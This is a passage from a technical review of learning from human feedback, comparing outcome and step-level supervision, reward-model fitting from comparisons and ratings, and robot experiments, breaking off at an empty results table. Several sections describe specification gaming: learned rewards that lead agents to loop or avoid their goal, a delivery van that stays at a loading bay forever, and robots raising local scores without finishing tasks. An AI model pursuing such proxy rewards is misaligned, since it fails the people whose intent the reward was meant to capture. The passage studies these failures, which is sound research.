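Developers of language models face a similar choice between judging only a model's final answer (outcome supervision) and judging every step of its reasoning (process supervision). Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that learning from a numerical total for each run is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to factors that grow polynomially with the length of the run, as long as the data cover the relevant behaviour.

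Their learner works from a fixed set of n recorded runs. It fits a reward model to the totals by least squares, fills in the missing step rewards, and passes the data to an ordinary learning algorithm. The error in the estimated return of a new policy is at most about

H^(3/2) × √(C log(N) / n)

Here the totals lie between 0 and 1, and N is the number of reward functions considered. C measures coverage as the largest ratio, across all states and actions, of how often the new policy takes an action in a state to how often the recorded policy did. If the new policy brakes at an amber light in half of its runs and the recorded cars did so in 5%, C is at least 10.

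Jia and colleagues show that coverage of single steps is enough. Earlier analyses often required coverage of whole runs, which is far more demanding. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten actions, it is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely to take the whole sequence.

This is surprising, because a reward model can predict a total correctly while making large errors that cancel. It might overrate the first half of a drive by 1 and underrate the second half by 1. Jia and colleagues argue that such errors cannot go undetected at a state that the recorded runs often pass through. Suppose cars reach a junction by either of two roads and leave by either of two others. The model overrates one approach road and one exit road by 1, and underrates the other two by 1. On some routes the errors cancel. But what happens after the junction depends only on the state there, not on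 how the car arrived, so the data also contain routes where both errors have the same sign. The predicted total is then wrong by 2, and the fit gets worse. If the error is +1 on both approaches and −1 on both exits, it cancels on every route through the junction and does no harm.

"No harder up to polynomial factors" still allows a large difference in practice. In this bound, the number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows with H³, so going from 10 steps to 300 would multiply it by 27,000. The true number may be much lower, since the bound may be loose. Jia and colleagues leave the removal of such factors to later work.

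The argument also requires the state to contain everything relevant to the future. A robot's state often comes close to this. The argument applies less well to a language model that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, because its state includes all the text so far, so covering every state amounts to covering every run. Robots have the same problem if the labels must take history into account, because each record of the past that the developer adds to the state, such as a count of lane changes, makes good coverage harder to get.

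In this theory, learning from comparisons takes more data than learning from each run's total reward. Jia and colleagues assume that the odds of preferring one run to another depend exponentially on the difference between their returns. Their error bound then contains the factor e²ⱽ, where V is the largest possible return, and this factor is about 22,000 when V = 5. The flat end of the sigmoid is again the cause. A rater who compares an excellent run with a terrible one almost always gives the same answer, which reveals little about the size of the difference.

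Jia and colleagues also consider learners that can restart from any step and see how the run ends. Such a learner can estimate each action's advantage over a given policy's usual behaviour. They prove that using these advantages as step rewards leads to the same best policy as the original rewards, while using the expected return after each action can lead to a worse one.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study learners that collect their own data. Again, totals are enough when it is possible to cover the relevant states and actions, and a similar guarantee holds for comparisons. But they construct a problem in which totals are exponentially worse even though each run has only two steps. The reward at each step is a curved function of a weighted sum of d features. A learner given the reward at each step needs a number of episodes that grows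 with d², while one given only the total needs a number that grows exponentially with d.

Chen and colleagues also warn that if the learner first fits a reward model to the totals and then explores as though the model were correct, it can get stuck in behaviour that never reveals the model's mistakes. Their algorithm avoids this by estimating rewards and future returns together.

### When rewards do not add up

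Most of these theorems assume that the value of a run is the sum of the values of its steps. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) studies tasks in which a single wrong step ruins the result, with examples from manufacturing and language-model reasoning. If each of 100 steps independently has a 99% chance of being correct, a learner that adds up correct steps would give the run an average score of 99 out of 100, but the chance that all the steps are correct is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

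In a drive, discomfort may roughly add up across steps, but 299 smooth steps do not make up for a collision. An additive reward function can represent a collision as a very large penalty. Under good-or-bad labels, this loosens the bound because the penalty increases r, the largest possible step reward in either direction. In the 20-step episode, raising r from 0.5 to 5 would raise the factor for a single label from 148 to e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. The bound describes the worst case, but with a penalty that large it no longer guarantees anything useful.

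Emadi also finds that if the label depends only on the final state, information about early steps fades exponentially, because each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad start. In an example with 50 manufacturing stages and 10,000 test items, final inspection can identify faults up to about 47 stages back when each stage keeps 85% of the signal. When each keeps 90%, the limit is 72 stages, so final inspection is enough for all 50. At 85%, doubling the number of items would extend the limit by only about four stages.

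In Efroni and colleagues' model, a jerky step lowers the total by the same amount whether it happens first or last. Checking a finished pile of laundry is closer to Emadi's case, where the effect of early steps fades. If the robot creases a sleeve early and smooths it out later, the final pile shows little sign of the mistake. So the label may give the learner the least information about how a run began in tasks where a person can judge the result at a glance.

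The remedy is to inspect the work along the way. Emadi proves that if every step blurs the signal equally, evenly spaced checkpoints make the hardest step as easy as possible to judge. If some steps blur it more, the checkpoints should be closer together there. To keep the amount of data manageable, the number of checkpoints has to grow almost in proportion to the length of the process. This doesn't contradict the finding that m hardly matters for totals, because Emadi's labels are not totals and, as he notes, the coverage that Jia and colleagues require fails in his setting.

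### Raters who change their minds

The usual models also assume that the rater applies the same rule in every episode. Some theorists drop this assumption and let an opponent choose new step rewards before each episode. This covers raters who become stricter over an afternoon. *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (2025) gives an algorithm whose regret still grows with √K, where K is the number of episodes. When the transitions are known, its bound matches the lower bound up to logarithmic terms. *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs* (Ito, Jamieson and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that works without advance information about which kind of rater is giving the feedback. With known transitions, its regret grows only with log K if the rewards follow a stable random pattern, and with √K if they change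 arbitrarily.

These guarantees are weaker than they sound. They only compare the learner with the best single policy for the whole period. If a passenger wants speed in the morning and comfort in the afternoon, that policy is a compromise, and matching it may satisfy the passenger at neither time. The guarantees also assume that each label is the sum of the step rewards, though those rewards can change from day to day. A passenger who follows the peak-end rule breaks this assumption on every drive, even if their taste is stable.

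### What labels cost

Regret measures lost reward, not the number of labels used. Ten segments provide ten labels per episode, so part of their advantage comes from having more feedback. Liu and colleagues' lower bound for verdicts, which grows with exp(Hr/2m) × √(mK), allows a rough correction. If actual regret followed this formula exactly, the 20-step episode with Hr = 10 would give the following figures for reaching the same average regret. The last two columns are relative to ten segments.

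| Segments | exp(Hr/2m) | Episodes needed | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 | 810 | 81 |
| 2 | 12.2 | 10.9 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.28 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

One verdict per episode requires by far the most episodes and the most labels in total, even though each episode needs only one label. Five segments need the fewest labels and ten need the fewest episodes, so judging all 20 steps minimises neither. On very short segments, good and bad behaviour both have hidden scores near zero, so each verdict is close to random. The simulations do not show such a turning point, since both groups report only that regret fell as m rose, and an algorithm need not follow a lower bound. Still, the formula does not support the idea that shorter segments are always better.

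If feedback is a numerical total and m hardly affects the number of episodes needed, labels after the first in each run add almost nothing, so a developer who pays per label should ask for one score per run. This holds only if a person can add up the value of every step without forgetting any, averaging them or giving extra weight to the end.

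## Turning one judgement of a run into rewards for its steps

Most practical systems that learn from judgements of clips or runs work in two stages. First, they fit a reward model, usually a neural network, that gives each step a number, so that the sum of these numbers over a clip or run accounts for people's judgement of it. Then an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy using the numbers as rewards for each step, even though people never judged the steps individually.

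### Fitting rewards to comparisons

Christiano and colleagues popularised this design with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). In their system, the policy produces recordings as it acts, while people compare pairs of clips from those recordings and the program keeps refitting the reward model to their answers.

The link between rewards and answers is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. If the predicted rewards add up to R₁ in the first clip and R₂ in the second,

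P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

For sums of 3 and 1, this gives 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or 88%. Sums of 103 and 101 give the same 88%, because only the difference counts.

Training adjusts the step rewards to make people's answers as likely as possible. The simplest model stores one reward for each kind of step. When a person prefers one clip, training raises the reward of every step in it and lowers the reward of every step in the other. The change is proportional to the probability the model had given to the opposite answer, so it is small for an expected answer (when that probability is 12%, for example) and large for a surprising one (88%). A kind of step that occurs equally often in both clips keeps its reward. The reward for hard braking therefore falls only if, over many pairs, the losing clips contain more of it than the winning ones.

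People also make mistakes unrelated to how close the two clips are. Christiano and colleagues assume that a person answers at random 10% of the time. This lowers the 88% to 84% and caps the predicted probability at 95%, however large the difference between the clips.

### What the answers leave open

Many sets of step rewards have the same sums, as the equations for smooth and jerky steps showed. Comparisons narrow down the possible sets even less than numerical scores do, because they do not fix the general level of the rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. If a reward model adds 2 to every step, the agent gains 1 point per step instead. For clips of equal length, the differences between sums stay the same, so the model fits every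 comparison as well as before. But the agent now does best by never reaching the goal. This is the same positive circuits problem as before, but it arises here without anyone giving too much praise.

Christiano and colleagues shift the rewards so that they average zero, which is an arbitrary choice. Many researchers make all episodes equally long, so that the overall level of the rewards no longer matters. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, instead let clips continue past the end of an episode and count each step after the end as 0. Clips then contain different numbers of real steps, so comparing them gives some information about the level.

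Varied data can resolve much of the remaining ambiguity, and the model's biases resolve the rest. If all the drives with hard braking happened on the same street, the labels cannot show whether people dislike the braking or the street. A network that receives only the car's speed and acceleration has to assign the low reward to the braking. One that receives camera images may assign it to the street, and the car would then learn to avoid that street.

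### Fitting rewards to ratings

The rating method of White and colleagues also adds up predicted rewards over a clip. It then rescales the sums so that the lowest in the data becomes 0 and the highest 1, and divides this range into one interval for each grade. If Bᵢ and Bᵢ₊₁ are the boundaries of grade i, and R is a clip's rescaled sum, the probability of that grade is proportional to

exp(−k (R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁))

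The number k describes how consistent the rater is. The exponent for a rating is positive when the clip falls inside that rating's interval and negative when it falls outside. With boundaries at 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1 and k = 10, a clip at 0.6 has a 13% chance of being rated "bad", 67% "fair" and 20% "good".

The program sets the boundaries according to how often the person used each grade. If someone called six of ten clips bad, three fair and one good, the program sorts the clips from lowest to highest predicted sum and puts one boundary halfway between the sixth and seventh and another halfway between the ninth and tenth. Strict and lenient raters therefore get different boundaries without the developer having to set them.

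Kharyal and colleagues object that this method pulls all clips with the same grade towards the middle of its interval, even if the person saw clear differences between them. The method does pull clips with intermediate grades away from the boundaries, but the objection is not quite right for the highest and lowest grades. In the example, the probability of "good" is higher at the very top of its interval (77%) than in the middle (64%).

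Kharyal and colleagues use only the order of the grades. Their program draws one run from each grade, predicts the three returns and ranks them from 0 upwards. The loss, which training tries to minimise, is the average squared difference between rank and grade. In their example, the person gave three runs the grades 1, 2 and 0, but the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1:

loss = [(0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²] / 3 = 2/3

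The second run is in the right place, and the other two need to swap. Ranks are normally whole numbers, so a slight change in the rewards would usually leave the loss unchanged and wouldn't show how to improve them. The program therefore uses "soft" ranks that change gradually. For returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, these are 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5 instead of 1, 0 and 2.

Kharyal and colleagues prove that, if the rater makes no errors and the ranks are exact, a reward function minimises this loss exactly when it gives every run a higher return than any run with a lower grade. The true reward function therefore always minimises the loss, which the older method does not guarantee. However, so does any function that orders the runs correctly but credits the wrong steps within them.

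Neither method determines the overall level of the rewards. Even if a rater calls two clips bad, adding 2 to every step reward changes neither the rescaled sums nor the order of equally long clips. A model fitted to ratings can therefore also make an agent avoid its goal.

### Dividing up a score

When the label for a run is a number, a reward model can learn step rewards that add up to it. This method is called return decomposition, and Efroni and colleagues' least-squares method is one version. Return decomposition takes a lot of computation when the model is a neural network and the runs are long, because the program has to evaluate every step of a run to use a single label.

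*Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2021) uses a random sample of steps instead. For a 300-step drive, the program might pick 30 steps, add up their predicted rewards and multiply by 10. The estimate is right on average, but its noise adds a penalty to the loss, and this penalty grows as the predicted rewards within a run differ more.

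Suppose a 300-step drive scores −1 because of one hard brake. If the model gives −1 to the brake and 0 to every other step, one sample in ten includes the brake and gives an estimate of −10, while the rest give 0. The penalty for this variation is 9. If the model instead gives −1/300 to each step, every sample gives an estimate of −1 and there is no penalty. The method therefore favours equal rewards for all steps unless the scores of other drives are inconsistent with them.

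Ren and colleagues welcome this effect because there are far fewer labels than steps, so many useless solutions fit the labels. The penalty was crucial for good results in their experiments, but it makes the model underestimate rare events. If the brake is the only step whose reward can differ from 0, the model with the lowest loss gives it −0.1 instead of −1. A fault that occurs in 30 of the 300 steps would keep about 79% of its true value. This distortion is worrying for driving, where the most important events are often brief. Larger samples reduce it, and using all the steps removes it.

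With a sample of one step, the method becomes uniform redistribution, which gives each kind of step the average score of the runs that contain it, divided by the number of steps. If drives with the windscreen wipers on score lower because people dislike riding in the rain, switching on the wipers gets a low reward.

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) divides up a run's score according to when it becomes predictable. A network reads the run from the beginning and predicts the final score after every step. Each step's reward is the change in the prediction. If the network predicts a score of 7 at the start, 7.5 after a smooth merge, 4.5 after a hard brake and 5 at the end, the merge gets a reward of 0.5, the brake −3 and the rest of the drive 0.5. Like the changes in Yu and colleagues' progress estimates, these rewards add up to the last prediction minus the first.

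Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that moving rewards between steps within runs leaves the best policies unchanged if each run's total reward stays the same. In the ideal case, each step's reward already includes all its expected consequences, so the learner can judge an action by its average immediate reward. However, blame may be misplaced if later states contain a record of earlier events. For example, if the car's state includes a count of hard brakes, the network can use the count to predict the lower total and may assign no blame to the braking itself.

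Both methods learned faster than rival programs in tests on games or simulated robots. But the computer scored every run automatically and exactly, so the tests do not show how well the methods work with a few hundred inconsistent human scores.

The same approach works if people score parts of a run, and some researchers call these scores bagged rewards. The step rewards within each part then have to add up to that part's score. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes a method that divides one score for the whole run among time intervals as well as single steps.

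### Rewards that depend on earlier steps

A person may object to a car changing lanes six times in 30 seconds even if each change is faultless. A reward that depends only on the present state and action cannot represent that objection. In video games, Christiano and colleagues let the reward depend on the last four images, and they suggest a network with memory for tasks in which the whole history matters.

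*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible model by Kim and colleagues as a weighted sum of rewards that can depend on history. If the weights can favour the worst and last moments of a ride, such a model could also fit passengers who follow the peak-end rule.

However, a model that fits the ratings more closely does not always lead to better driving. A model that reproduced the peak-end rule would still reward a car for driving on after an emergency stop. The developer would therefore have to use one formula to predict the ratings and another, such as the plain sum of the discomfort, to train the car. The policy also needs the history of the run as input, because otherwise the same action in the same state earns different rewards with no apparent cause.

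### Judging decisions instead of rewards

All these methods assume that people judge a clip by what happens in it. Knox and colleagues give a counterexample with two clips. In one, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before it hits. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards because only the second contains any damage, but most people would probably prefer the second.

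Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by their regret. The theorems on learning speed use this word for the reward lost over a whole training period. Here it means how far the decisions in one clip fall short of the best ones available:

regret = [V\*(s₁) − Q\*(s₁, a₁)] + [V\*(s₂) − Q\*(s₂, a₂)] + …

V\*(s) and Q\*(s, a) are the expected returns from a state and from an action in it, as in the advantage formula, but they assume that the agent acts in the best way from then on instead of as usual. Each bracket is therefore 0 for a best action and positive for any other. If chance plays no part, the formula simplifies to

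regret = V\*(start) − (sum of rewards + V\*(end))

If a crash costs 100 points and a scrape 5, the two clips compare as follows:

| Clip | Best return from the start | Rewards in the clip | Best return from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car heads for the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Car escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of each answer again follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with the regrets in place of the sums and the lower regret preferred.

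If two complete runs start in the same state and chance plays no part, both accounts predict the same answer, because nothing happens after the end. With clips, the rater has to imagine what comes next, so their predictions can differ. Luck is still a problem with complete runs. For example, a car that overtakes on a blind bend collects good rewards if it happens to meet nobody, even though overtaking there was a bad decision.

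To test the two accounts, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid. Each move costs money, reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep loses $50. Participants steered the van, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had not understood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

They measured each account by its average prediction loss, where lower is better. Guessing gives 0.69, while summed rewards gave 0.62 and regret gave 0.57. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the answers people actually gave. Regret predicts better, but both accounts leave most of the variation unexplained. Among pairs with the same difference in rewards, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more. This is stronger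 evidence that summed rewards don't fully explain people's preferences.

Reward models based on regret also led to good policies more often than those based on summed reward when there were few answers. With many answers, both kinds led to nearly perfect policies, but the summed-reward method did so only with extra pairs that Knox and colleagues had collected specifically to improve it. Without those pairs, its policies did worse than moving at random.

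Knox and colleagues also prove that an unlimited number of answers based on regret is always enough to find the best policy, while the same number based on summed rewards may not be. Suppose an agent can take 0 points for certain or gamble, with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. The gamble is worth taking, but would not be if the prize were 9. In both cases, an error-free rater who compares outcomes prefers winning to the safe option and the safe option to losing, so nobody can tell from the answers whether the agent should gamble. A rater who compares decisions prefers the gamble only when the prize is 11.

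This advantage depends on raters who can recognise the best decision. Participants in the van game knew all the prices and could see the whole map, whereas few passengers know whether a detour will avoid a traffic jam.

### When a learner mistakes good decisions for rewards

Knox and colleagues showed in 2023 that if people judge by regret, software that assumes they judge by summed rewards learns the optimal advantage instead of a reward function. The optimal advantage is a single step's regret with the sign reversed, so the best action in each state gets 0 and every other action gets a negative number.

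If the program learns these numbers exactly, the mistake does little harm. An agent that uses them as rewards still finds the best policy, and does so sooner, because each number already accounts for the action's later consequences. Knox and colleagues suggest this may explain why the summed-reward method has worked so well even though it describes people badly.

However, errors in the learned numbers can do serious damage. If the best actions get slightly more than 0, they can form loops with a positive total, and if they get slightly less, the agent may end the episode as soon as possible. In 1,080 simulated training runs on small grids, Knox and colleagues compared using the numbers as rewards with choosing the action that had the highest number. The results differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of these, the sign of the best available loop's total predicted which method did better. Adding steps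 worth 0 after the end of the episode brought the numbers closer to the right level, but the agents were often still somewhat biased towards ending the episode or avoiding its end.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a worse outcome. Its example has three states, which can be pictured as a delivery van's day. The van waits about 1,000 steps for an order, spends one step at the loading bay for a reward of −1, and earns 100 for the delivery before it waits again. The best policy earns about 0.1 per step. People who compare short clips may prefer those that end at the loading bay, because a delivery comes next. If the reward model then gives the loading bay a reward of 5, a van that stays there forever earns 5 per step under the model, while one that makes deliveries still earns only about 0.1. In reality, the van that stays loses 1 at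 every step, the worst possible result.

The two papers reach different conclusions partly because they use different reward models. Marklund and colleagues give rewards to states, so being at the loading bay earns reward whatever the van does there. Knox and colleagues give rewards to actions in states, so a correctly fitted model penalises staying there. Marklund and colleagues prove their result for comparisons of single moves from the same state. They write that with longer clips, the learned function becomes a mixture of reward and future value, which can still mislead the agent. They expect problems wherever the rewarding states are hard to revisit and a promising but low-reward state is easy to stay in. They concede that their formal definition of the mistake is probably too strict for real tasks.

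### Raters with wrong beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, point out that a learner using regret can also mistake a person's false belief for a preference. Suppose a passenger prefers a clip in which the car turns left because she thinks the side street is a shortcut, when it is a dead end. A learner that knows it is a dead end, and assumes she knows too, can explain her answer only by concluding that she values something in the side street, so it learns to drive there.

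Their alternative is to give each clip a score of

sum of rewards + V(end)

where V is the return that the person expects after the clip, whether or not she is right. The learner fits the rewards and V separately, and trains the policy on the rewards alone. In the example, V absorbs the mistaken belief about the shortcut, and the learned rewards can still say that she wants to arrive quickly. In chess, V can explain why people like to capture the queen, so the learner need not treat the capture as a goal in itself.

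Marklund and Van Roy prove that this method recovers the right goals under certain assumptions about how people's choices between clips relate to what they want in the long run. It also works if people judge by summed rewards, because V can then be 0 everywhere. Their tests use simulated choices, so it is still unknown whether a few hundred human answers are enough to separate goals from beliefs.

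Marklund and Van Roy cite Christiano and colleagues' reward models, which gave rewards in anticipation of later ones, as evidence that people take the future into account. But in the experiment where those models slightly outperformed the true reward, a program had given the 1,400 answers based only on the rewards in each clip. A reward model can therefore learn to anticipate rewards even when the rater does not, perhaps because certain states often occur shortly before rewarded ones.

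### Learning a policy without a reward model

If people's answers reveal which decisions are best, the learner may not need rewards. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) trains a policy directly on comparisons. It uses a version of reinforcement learning that favors some randomness in the agent's actions. In this version, the optimal advantage of an action equals α log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability that the best policy takes action a in state s, and α sets how strongly randomness is favored. The method substitutes this expression into the regret version of the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy to fit people's answers.

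Suppose α = 1, there is no discounting, and a policy gives each of the two actions in the first clip a probability of 50%, and the two actions in the second clip 50% and 10%. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.25 for the first clip and 0.05 for the second, so the policy predicts an 83% chance (0.25 / 0.30) that a person prefers the first clip. If people choose the second clip more often than this, training makes the actions in that clip more likely. The general level of the rewards isn't a problem, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1.

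Assigning credit to individual steps remains a problem. Hejna and colleagues show that, with limited data, many policies fit the human feedback equally well, and some favour actions that never appear in the recordings. They therefore change the formula to favour recorded actions. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on this method and measures each action's probability relative to its probability under a reference policy.

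The direct method beat a conventional reward-learning method on five of six simulated robot-arm tasks when the robot received exact positions. With camera images, the two did about equally well on most tasks. These tests used one programmed answer for every two clips, and the answers followed regret, as the direct method assumes. Hejna and colleagues also used 100 or 500 human comparisons of simulated walking and hopping robots. The table shows the average scores, where higher is better. The history-dependent model is by Kim and colleagues.

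| Robot and number of comparisons | Plain summed rewards | History-dependent rewards | Direct policy learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

Direct learning did best in one task, about as well as the best method in another, and much worse than the other two methods in a third. Hejna and colleagues suspect it failed there because a single person gave the answers by following rules planned in advance. The methods also differ in how they train the policy, so the table is not a clean test of how people judge clips.

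### Changing the raters to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept the formula and tried to change how people answer. They used the van game again and randomly assigned people to different conditions. When the screen showed each clip's summed reward or regret, people's answers shifted towards the measure they saw. Developers could not do this in practice, because they would already need to know the reward function.

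Training the people who give feedback is more realistic. Ten people learned to calculate summed rewards, ten learned to calculate regret, and ten got no lesson. Both lessons made people's answers fit the intended formula better. The regret lesson also led to better policies, but the summed-reward lesson led to worse ones. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say this is because the summed-reward formula doesn't identify the right reward function.

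In another experiment, people had the lesson in the van game and then compared clips from a different game. Only the summed-reward lesson still had an effect. People who had learned to calculate regret found it harder to concentrate, so they may have been tired. The regret lesson also had less room to improve answers, because untrained people's answers already fitted regret better than the summed-reward group's answers fitted summed rewards after training.

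The easiest change is to reword the question. Nine people answered each of three versions: "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The two more specific questions led to good policies more often than the question about preference, but only the one about outcomes produced a statistically significant shift in the answers. This result is tentative because the test treats answers as independent, although each person gave many.

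Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people turn their wishes into answers without changing the wishes. But the researchers taught participants the van's prices, so the experiments cannot show whether such training would change passengers' own wishes.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest asking raters both kinds of question, because winning a lottery is better than losing it but buying a ticket is still a bad decision. A rater could then say that the drive went well when the car overtook on a blind bend and met nobody, but that the car should not overtake like that again.

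## Learning experiments that change how much behaviour each label covers

A developer can train the same robot on labels that cover different amounts of behaviour and compare how well it performs. In most of these experiments, a program that knows the true reward function provides the labels instead of a person, so the experiments measure how much the learner gains from a label but not how hard the label is for a person to give.

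### Clips of one or two seconds

For *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano and colleagues hired contractors, described each task in one or two sentences, and asked them to compare pairs of clips. Each clip lasted 1.5 seconds on the eight simulated robot tasks (15 to 60 steps, depending on the task) and 1.7 seconds on the seven Atari games. Contractors took three to five seconds per answer on average, so each experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

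With 700 human answers per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the task's own reward. A human answer was usually at least half as useful as a programmed one, and on some tasks just as useful. On a task with a four-legged robot, human answers worked better, apparently because the contractors had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The games were harder, even with 5,500 answers each. In Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

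Christiano and colleagues then repeated the robot tasks with single frames instead of clips. Performance was much worse because a comparison of two frames contains less information than a comparison of two clips. They estimate that matching the original results would have taken significantly more comparisons. A program made the comparisons in this test, so the drop cannot be due to people struggling with still images.

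Christiano and colleagues also report varying clip length with human raters, but they published no figures. Longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip and significantly less helpful per frame. Raters needed a while to understand the situation in very short clips, so shortening a clip further saved hardly any time. With longer clips, judging time grew roughly in proportion to length. The researchers tried to choose the shortest clip length at which judging time began to grow this way.

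A simple example shows why that is a sensible choice. Suppose that a rater takes four seconds to judge any clip of up to 1.5 seconds, that judging time grows in proportion to clip length after that, and that the information in an answer grows with the square root of clip length. Compared with a 1.5-second clip, a clip a quarter as long provides half the information in the same four seconds, and a clip four times as long provides twice the information but takes 16 seconds. Both provide half as much information per second of the rater's time. The best length would be different for a car, because a rater may need longer to understand a junction than a hopping robot.

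Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole runs. Christiano and colleagues report gathering about 100 times as many comparisons as that work, with less than ten times as much human time. This gives some indication of how much human time each comparison takes, but because the tasks and learning methods also differed, it doesn't show which length trains a better robot.

### The same number of answers or the same viewing time

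Later experiments that vary segment length often keep the number of answers fixed. This favours long segments, because the rater sees more behaviour for each answer, but the advantage is often small. Knox and colleagues had a program compare segments of 1 to 20 steps in their delivery task. Longer segments clearly improved the learned policies in some settings but had little or no effect in others.

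*LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning several goals at once, used 300 comparisons per teacher with segments of 50, 35 or 1 steps. Short segments worked, but longer ones did better, possibly because they gave the reward model more context. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared segments of 25 and 200 steps on a simulated walking robot. The researchers expected longer segments to help, but the two lengths led to similar results on most tasks. They suggest that walking is so repetitive that a short segment shows what matters. This explanation would not apply to a drive in which a single junction differs from everything before it.

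The segment length used in learning can also matter after labelling is finished. *PAWS* (2026) trained a model on 500 comparisons of 64-step segments, then used it to improve policies over segments of 64, 32, 16 or 8 steps. Success fell with each reduction in length, although the model relied on the same human or programmed judgements throughout. A developer who collects judgements of long segments can therefore lose some of the benefit by using them to guide learning over very short segments.

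Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, instead keep the viewing time fixed, so that shorter segments mean more answers. As in Marklund and Van Roy's model, the rater judges a segment by its rewards plus a guess about what the robot will earn afterwards. The guess can be wrong by up to ν. If the rater watches N steps in total, cut into segments of length L, the error in the estimated value of the policy is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

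(1 / (1 − γ)) × √(L × log(2/δ) / N) + γᴸ⁻¹ × ν

where γ is the discount factor. The first term grows with L because longer segments leave fewer samples to average. The second shrinks with L because the guess concerns a more distant future, which counts for less.

For example, let γ be 0.9 and every reward lie between 0 and 1, so that no return exceeds 10, and suppose the guess can be wrong by up to 5. For 95% confidence, the segment length that minimises the bound increases with viewing time, from about 26 steps if the rater watches 2,500 steps to about 34 if the rater watches 10,000.

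Assmus and colleagues found the same pattern with a simulated running robot. They tried segments of 5 to 40 steps at six viewing budgets, and the best length rose with the budget. In tests on three simulated robots with the longest runs, their method with a well-chosen segment length also beat three methods that compare whole runs. However, those methods differ from theirs in other ways besides label length.

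People spend time deciding and answering as well as watching, so equal viewing time does not mean equal work. The simulated rater here answered 50 times for every pair. With 1,000-step runs, 20-step segments and the standard budget, training would take more than 11 million answers. The model also leaves out the effort of understanding a new clip, which is why Christiano and colleagues avoided very short ones.

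### One label for a run against local labels

Training with labels that each cover less behaviour can also produce a worse robot. In *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling*, Kang, Shin and colleagues (2026) taught simulated robot arms to imitate successful runs. A program measured each run's speed and labelled the run from 0 to 3, with an equal number of runs at each level. After training, the researchers asked the robot for level 3 runs, added its successful attempts to the data, recalculated all the labels and trained it again.

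In one version, every step in a run had the run's label. In another, each step had its own label, based on the speed within eight steps either side of it. Arms usually move faster when approaching an object than when inserting it, so the program compared each step only with steps from the same tenth of a run. A third version used both labels.

After nine rounds of new data on the Square task, the version with one label per run succeeded in 84.3% of attempts, compared with 48.0% for local labels and 71.0% for both kinds of label. It was also the fastest, at 6.08 millimetres per step compared with 4.80 and 5.07. On Transport, a harder task, the success rates were 13.3%, 3.7% and 4.0% in the same order, at similar speeds.

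Kang and colleagues explain that a local speed still reflects the stage of the task as much as how well the robot is doing it, so a robot can raise its local score without getting closer to finishing. The result comes from a single training run per version, and a person judging a step might allow for the stage of the task better than the program did. All three versions also learned only from successful runs, so even the one with local labels depended on a judgement of the whole run.

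### Reports on episodes, motions and skills

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, varied the length of feedback in a different kind of learning, which uses no human feedback or reward model. An AI coding agent writes a program that controls a robot, a simulator runs the program, and the agent reads an automatically generated report and edits the program.

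The feedback tests used the model Claude Opus 5. Within each task, every version started from the same program and only the report changed. One kind of report described the scene at the start and end of each episode. Another described every motion, such as closing the gripper. The third described every skill, which is a meaningful step of the program and may involve no movement, such as finding an object in a camera image. The table shows success rates in percent on layouts for which the agent had received no feedback.

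| Task | First program, before any report | Episode reports | Motion reports | Skill reports |
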